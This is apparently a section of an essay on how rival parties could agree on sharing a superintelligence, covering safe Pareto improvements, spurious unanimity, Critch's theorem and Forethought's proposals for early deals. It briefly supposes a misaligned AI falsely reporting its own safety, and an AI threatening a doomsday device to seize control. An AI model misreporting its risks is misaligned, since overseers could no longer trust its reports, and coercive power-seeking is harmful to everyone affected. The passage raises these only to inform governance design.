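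SPIs may also lead agents to demand more, as insurance can make drivers careless. An agent might demand 60% of a resource because it expects an SPI to soften any conflict, but only 50% if it knew its opponent would refuse the SPI. If the opponent then refuses after all, the SPI has made a real conflict more likely. DiGiovanni considers requiring each agent to make the same demands it would make if it knew its opponent would refuse. Designers could similarly exclude from the baseline any weapons that a state built only because it expected a bargain.

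### How SPIs differ from fair Pareto improvements

| | Fair Pareto improvement | Safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | A world that designers specify, such as one without superintelligence | However the parties would otherwise have bargained |
| Who gets what | A rule that designers can defend as fair | The parties make the same demands as before |
| Main requirement | A forecast of each person's life in the baseline | Commitments that others can verify |

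Parties can accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) without sharing an idea of fairness, which is a great advantage among rivals who agree on almost nothing. But an SPI does not correct an unfair distribution of power. If Ann can extort 10 points and leave Ben with 0, an SPI makes a breakdown less harmful, but Ann can still extort the points. An SPI also gives nothing to people outside the negotiations, whereas Dalrymple's proposal counts every citizen.

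Even when an SPI works, the result may be grim. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI demands half of the control over a successor, and another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their SPI is to try to seize power without using the device, which is much better than doomsday but still unfair. A project could use both approaches by aiming for a fair bargain and preparing an SPI in case the negotiations fail.

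### When a powerful party would rather fight

A party that expects to win may see no reason to accept any bargain. To test this objection, suppose Ann and Ben could fight for control of the AI. Fighting destroys 20 of the 130 points, the winner takes the other 110, and the loser gets nothing. The table shows what Ann expects from fighting and the most Ben can get in a deal she likes at least as much as fighting.

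| Ann's chance of winning | Ann expects from fighting | Most she would leave Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 75 |
| 68% | 75 | 55 |
| 90% | 99 | 31 |
| 100% | 110 | 20 |

Ann would accept the fair division given by the Nash solution, 75 for her and 55 for Ben, over fighting only if her chance of winning is below about 68%. But even if she is certain to win, some deals are better for her than fighting and still leave Ben above his baseline of 10. The objection therefore counts more against the fair division than against the guaranteed minimum.

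The minimum also fails if one side is certain to win and fighting would destroy little. If fighting destroyed only 5 points, Ann would expect 125 from it, so no deal could both satisfy her and leave Ben with 10. A company that already controls a superintelligence might be in this position. Only its own values, or a commitment it can no longer escape, would then protect everyone else.

A strong party has to concede less under an SPI. Ann and Ben could simulate the war and give the winner everything, which would save the 20 points a real war would destroy. With a 90% chance of winning, Ann would expect 117 points instead of 99, and Ben 13 instead of 11. This gives Ann a reason to agree. But Ben would still lose everything nine times out of ten, and something would have to stop the loser from starting a real war.

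Simulation is most useful when both sides are overconfident. If Ann and Ben each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 77 points from fighting. Together they want 154 points, so no division of the 130 points satisfies both. Each would expect 91 points from a simulated war, so both prefer it to a real one. But they would have to trust the same simulation, and people who disagree about who would win a war may also disagree about how to simulate one.

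## Agreeing when people disagree about the risks

Nobody can know how a project to build a superintelligence will turn out, so agreeing to one is a gamble. Even if everyone expects to gain, the result may leave some or all of them worse off. People may also disagree about the odds, and sometimes everyone expects to gain only because someone has the odds wrong.

### Better prospects and better results

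A plan is an ex ante Pareto improvement if it improves people's prospects, as they judge them before anyone knows what will happen. It is an ex post Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off in the actual result. Suppose that s is one way things could turn out, and that person i gives it the probability Pᵢ(s). That person's gain over the baseline is then uᵢ(s) − dᵢ(s), and the tests are:

- Ex ante: each person's average gain, weighted by Pᵢ(s), is at least 0.
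- Ex post: each person's gain is at least 0 in the s that actually happens. A plan is certain to pass only if this holds for every possible s.

Under both tests, at least one person also has to gain.

Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies is an ex ante calculation. Almost no risky project would pass the ex post test for a large population. Suppose an AI offers everyone a treatment that adds ten healthy years but kills one patient in ten million. Most people would probably accept, but about 800 of eight billion patients would die.

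Even a perfectly safe plan can fail the ex post test if the baseline is risky. Suppose a man would have an even chance of 0 or 100 points without the AI, an average of 50. If the AI gives him 60 for certain, his expected score rises, but there is a 50% chance that he would have done better without it. A world without superintelligence contains many gambles like this, including careers, illnesses and wars. To be sure of passing the test, the AI would have to give each person a life at least as good as the best one they might have had without it.

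If the winners gain more than the losers lose, the AI can compensate the losers by transferring enough to bring them back to their baselines. Compensation can't help people who have died, and it is impossible if the project fails for everyone.

Designers can still apply the ex post test to risks the AI creates on purpose, such as the lottery that gave heretics a one-in-four chance of punishment, and the ex ante test to risks nobody can avoid.

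### When both sides expect to gain

Suppose a project gives Ann and Ben 100 points each if it succeeds and takes 100 points from each if it fails. Ann puts the chance of success at 90%, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points. Ben puts it at 30%, so he expects to lose 40 points and refuses. If Ann gives him 50 points in advance, she expects to gain 30 overall and he expects to gain 10, so both agree.

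The payment doesn't change what the project does. The project is worth 160 points to Ann and Ben together on Ann's odds, but loses them 80 on Ben's. Ben has agreed to a project that he expects to do more harm than good, because he expects Ann to bear the harm.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement carries no moral weight when people's reasons conflict. He imagines a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a quickly modernising neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening their traditions. Both groups want the bridge, but one will be disappointed. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, mentions a more dangerous case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

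Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". He argues that an organisation deciding whether to fund the bridge needs a reason, and a preference isn't enough because it may express only a taste, or people may have overlooked some of the consequences. The organisation therefore has to consider people's reasons, which conflict here. Their agreement doesn't settle whether to fund the bridge, though this isn't an argument against funding it.

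People commonly agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, this happens whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. There are then infinitely many such choices.

Suppose an AI has one consistent set of probabilities and values and always follows people's unanimous preferences. A related theorem shows that if people differ in both their beliefs and their values, the AI must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's values outright. Under a stronger version of the unanimity rule, no such AI is possible. Mongin reports that most writers respond by giving up the unanimity rule.

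### Replies to Mongin

People may be entitled to take a risk together even if their reasons conflict. Mongin partly accepts this. He distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. He doesn't think spurious unanimity discredits democratic sovereignty. John Broome also separates the two ideas in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it is an attempt to connect what people prefer with what is good.

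Dalrymple's practical argument for his proposal depends on governments cooperating, which they may do even if their forecasts conflict. Their consent is not enough to support the moral claim that the AI makes everyone better off, because conflicting forecasts cannot all be right.

Another reply is to restrict the principle. Mongin considers counting a unanimous preference only if people also agree about which outcomes are more probable and which are better. This would avoid the theorem. It would also exclude Ann and Ben's deal, because she thinks success is more likely than failure and he thinks the opposite.

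But Mongin also shows that people can agree about probabilities and still mislead an observer. His example uses balls in an urn, but the same thing could happen in an AI project. Suppose a system has two components, each with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, and the two flaws together would cause a disaster but either alone is harmless. Two companies each inspect one component, and both find a flaw. Each puts the risk of disaster at 5%, because the other component has a 5% chance of being flawed. An observer who knows how they reached that figure can infer that both flaws exist and that disaster is certain, but averaging the two estimates would still give 5%. The companies would discover the danger by sharing their findings, so designers should have the parties share their evidence before recording how much they disagree.

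In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler propose a weaker restriction. They accept a unanimous choice only if there is also a single set of probabilities on which everyone would gain. Ann and Ben's deal passes, because with an 80% chance of success she would expect 10 and he would expect 110. The test excludes pure bets but allows some projects that one party expects to do more harm than good. A designer could exclude this deal by requiring the total gain to be positive on every party's odds, but then one extreme pessimist could block almost anything.

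### Critch's theorem

An AI can respect unanimous preferences without adopting one person's beliefs if it uses different beliefs for different people. Critch worked out what such an AI would have to do when two parties choose its policy, a complete plan of what it will do after anything it might observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy raises one party's expected utility without lowering the other's, where each party's expected utility is calculated from its own beliefs.

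Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ for which the AI always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here P₁ is the probability that the first party's beliefs assigned to everything the AI has observed so far, and E₁ is the utility that this party would now expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second party. The AI therefore uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party. It also gives more weight over time to the party whose predictions prove more accurate. If the parties have the same beliefs, the AI maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

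The proof takes three steps.

1. The AI can choose between policies at random, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities.
2. Each party's expected utility is a sum over all the possible histories of observations, and the party multiplies each history's utility by its own probability for that history.
3. The AI can plan for each history separately. After any given history, it maximises that history's part of the sum, where each party's weight is multiplied by the probability that the party gave to the history.

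Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the theorem with a robot that divides a cake between its two owners, here Ann and Ben. Each values a whole cake at 30 points, half at 20 and none at 0. Ann is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Ben is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

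Suppose another cake arrives the next day and each person's odds stay the same. The robot starts with equal weights. If the first cake is red, the robot multiplies Ann's weight by 0.9 and Ben's by 0.1, so the ratio becomes 9 to 1 and Ann gets that cake. The table shows what happens to the second cake.

| First cake | Second cake | Ann's weight to Ben's | Who gets the second cake |
|---|---|---|---|
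| Red | Red | 81 to 1 | Ann |
| Red | Green | 1 to 1 | Half each |
| Green | Red | 1 to 1 | Half each |
| Green | Green | 1 to 81 | Ben |

Each person expects 54.9 points from the two cakes, compared with 40 from equal splits. No fixed weights could give everyone this much, because at least one person would then expect no more than 20 from each cake.

Critch compares the policy to settling a bet. Rival states that disagree about the future can each expect to do better from a shared AI than if they agreed, because each expects to win the bet. He hopes the policy will make sharing an AI more attractive to them than racing to build separate ones.

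But these gains are a clear case of spurious unanimity. Whatever colour the first cake is, Ann and Ben get 30 points between them instead of the 40 they would have had by sharing it. Ann gains from the bet only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Ben only if it is below one-third. No single probability satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test.

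The theorem also does not solve the original bargaining problem. A policy that gives everything to one party is Pareto-optimal, as Critch points out, so designers still need a baseline and a rule for choosing the starting weights. He assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own in response, but they may have reasons to misreport what they believe.

### Whether the loser can call the result fair

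*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the idea with a simple program that moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. The first party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move will succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice makes a fifth of moves fail.

When the ice wasn't slippery, the program first headed for goal 2. Each successful move was 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely under the first party's beliefs as under the second's, so eight in a row multiplied the first party's relative weight by about 6, and the program then turned towards goal 1. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero. Multiplying zero by later probabilities still gives zero, so a party that is too confident can permanently lose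 all its influence.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much the losing party expected to get at each stage. When the second party lost, its expectations stayed high until the program changed direction and then fell sharply, whereas the first party's expectations collapsed immediately when it lost. A loser may be tempted to end the cooperation once its expectations fall. Critch and Russell likewise say that such contracts could help negotiations only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

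If the cake is red, Ben has some reason to accept the result. The terms were symmetrical, he preferred them to an equal split, and he would have taken the whole cake if he had been right. But he may have predicted badly because he had less access to information, and then the policy takes influence from people who were already at a disadvantage. He can also lose influence over matters unrelated to his mistake. If a state misjudged the speed of AI progress, for example, the AI might give little weight to the health of that state's citizens.

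Limiting the bets to gains above the baseline would make the result easier to defend. Ben could then lose his share of what the AI adds, but not what he would have had without it. Both people would expect to gain less, since neither could stake as much.

Bets also conflict with Dalrymple's plan to let people change course at regular intervals. After a red cake, Ben would ask to restore equal weights. If he could expect to succeed, Ann would have no reason to accept the bet, and they would go back to sharing each cake equally.

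### Deals that depend on shared uncertainty

People can also gain from an early deal when they agree about the odds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that people would have to make before or early in an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress. Each party gives up something in one possible future in return for something in another. So the deal is no longer possible once everyone knows which future has arrived, just as a homeowner can't buy insurance after the house burns down.

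The first kind of deal divides resources before anyone knows who will win them, as Bostrom and colleagues also recommend. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have even odds of getting 10,000 units or 1. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather have 5,000 each.

Forethought measures the surplus from such a deal as what remains after each side gets just enough to make the deal as good as taking its chances. The surplus is 98% of all resources when the odds are even, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning and only 9% when it has a 99% chance. If the odds are even today but one side or the other will have a 90% chance by next year, waiting would reduce the surplus from 98% to 60%. The leading side may still want to hold out for a larger share, but the other can offer it enough to make an immediate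 deal better for both.

The second kind of deal concerns how much there will be to divide. Suppose that two people will each have 100 units if resources are plentiful and 10 if they are scarce, and that both outcomes are equally likely. One person is cautious and the other cares only about the average. The cautious person agrees to give the other 30 units if resources are plentiful, and to receive 8 if they are scarce. The other person's average rises from 55 to 66. For the cautious person, the original prospects were as good as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the new ones are as good as a guaranteed 35.5.

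The third kind concerns moral questions that people expect to answer later. In Forethought's example, Ava and a partner with no strong moral views each have 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. They agree that he will give her all his units if the theory is true, and she will give him 6 of hers if it is false. He then has 50.4 units on average instead of 50, and the good that she expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. An AI that both of them trust could decide whether the theory is true, though they would first have to agree on the model and the exact question.

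Each of these deals improves everyone's prospects but leaves somebody worse off in the end. The country that would have won gives up half of its prize, and Ava loses 6 units if the theory is false. None of the deals depends on disagreement about the odds, so they avoid the problem with Ann and Ben's deal. Mongin's restricted principle would still give them no weight, because the parties rank the possible outcomes differently. This suggests that the principle is too strict, since the parties to much ordinary insurance also rank the outcomes differently.

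### Reasons to wait and ways to void a deal

Forethought mainly worries that people will make irreversible decisions before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People might make a similar mistake by selling their claims to other star systems, and they could not earn the wealth back if AI had made their labour almost worthless.

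A bad result does not prove that a deal was a mistake. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has lost the premium but made a sensible choice. Someone who sold a claim to a star without understanding what it could be worth made a bad choice even if the claim turns out to be worthless. Forethought would like to void deals of the second sort and uphold those of the first, and proposes several safeguards:

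- Judges could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what the parties could have known at the time. Courts already do this in cases of duress or serious mistake, but they don't usually release people from a contract because of poor judgement.
- The parties could name a future AI model in the contract and agree to cancel the deal if the model finds that they had thought it through badly.
- Society could limit how much anyone may stake, for example to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.
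- People might have to pass a test showing that they understand a deal before they sign it.

The loser will usually have a reason to claim the deal was a mistake. One remedy is to give the judge only the information the parties had when they signed, without revealing who won. This may be easier with an AI judge, as long as its training data ends before the result. The limit on stakes is the most dependable safeguard, because it requires no judgement about anyone's reasons. Cancelling a deal between states would achieve little once the winner was strong enough to ignore the judge.

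Power-sharing deals are hard to enforce mainly because a state that becomes sure of winning has a strong reason to break its promise. Forethought suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace so that neither can overpower the other, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement, but it is unsure whether either would work. It still considers power-sharing deals the most promising kind, though the hardest to achieve, and favours gradually allowing the safest early deals.

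### What a specification should record

A specification should state whose probabilities the AI uses for each purpose. The AI has to use Ben's probabilities when deciding whether he consents. To check whether a project does more good than harm, designers need a single forecast that all parties can inspect. If that forecast gives a 60% chance of success, Ann and Ben's project is worth 40 points in total, although Ben will still want compensation. The AI should not be the only source for estimates of its own risk of failure, because a misaligned system might report that it is safe.

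The type of compensation matters as much as the amount. Instead of paying Ben 50 in advance, Ann could promise him 100 if the project fails.

| Deal | Ann expects | Ben expects | Result if it succeeds | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | +80 | −40 | 100 and 100 | −100 and −100 |
| Ann pays 50 in advance | +30 | +10 | 50 and 150 | −150 and −50 |
| Ann pays 100 if it fails | +70 | +30 | 100 and 100 | −200 and 0 |

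Both prefer the promise, because Ann thinks she will probably never have to pay and Ben thinks she probably will. The promise also keeps Ben from falling below the baseline whatever happens. By Ben's odds, the project still loses 80 points in total, but Ann now bears the whole loss.

The specification should also record when the parties consent, since their forecasts may change between signing and launch. Suppose late tests make Ann less confident. If she has already paid Ben, she will go ahead as long as she thinks the chance of success is above 50%. If she instead owes him 100 should the project fail, she will cancel it once her estimate falls below 67%. Asking everyone to consent again just before launch would also protect Ben, but it would let any party demand better terms at the last moment.

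Finally, designers need to check that the compensation could still be paid after the failure it is meant to cover. Ann's promise is worth 100 to Ben only if she can still pay after losing 100 herself. If the failure were financial, a fund set aside before launch would remove that doubt. But if the failure would kill everyone, Ben could not be compensated afterward. His expectation would again be −40, and Ann could get his agreement only by paying him more than 40 before the launch, early enough for him to use it.
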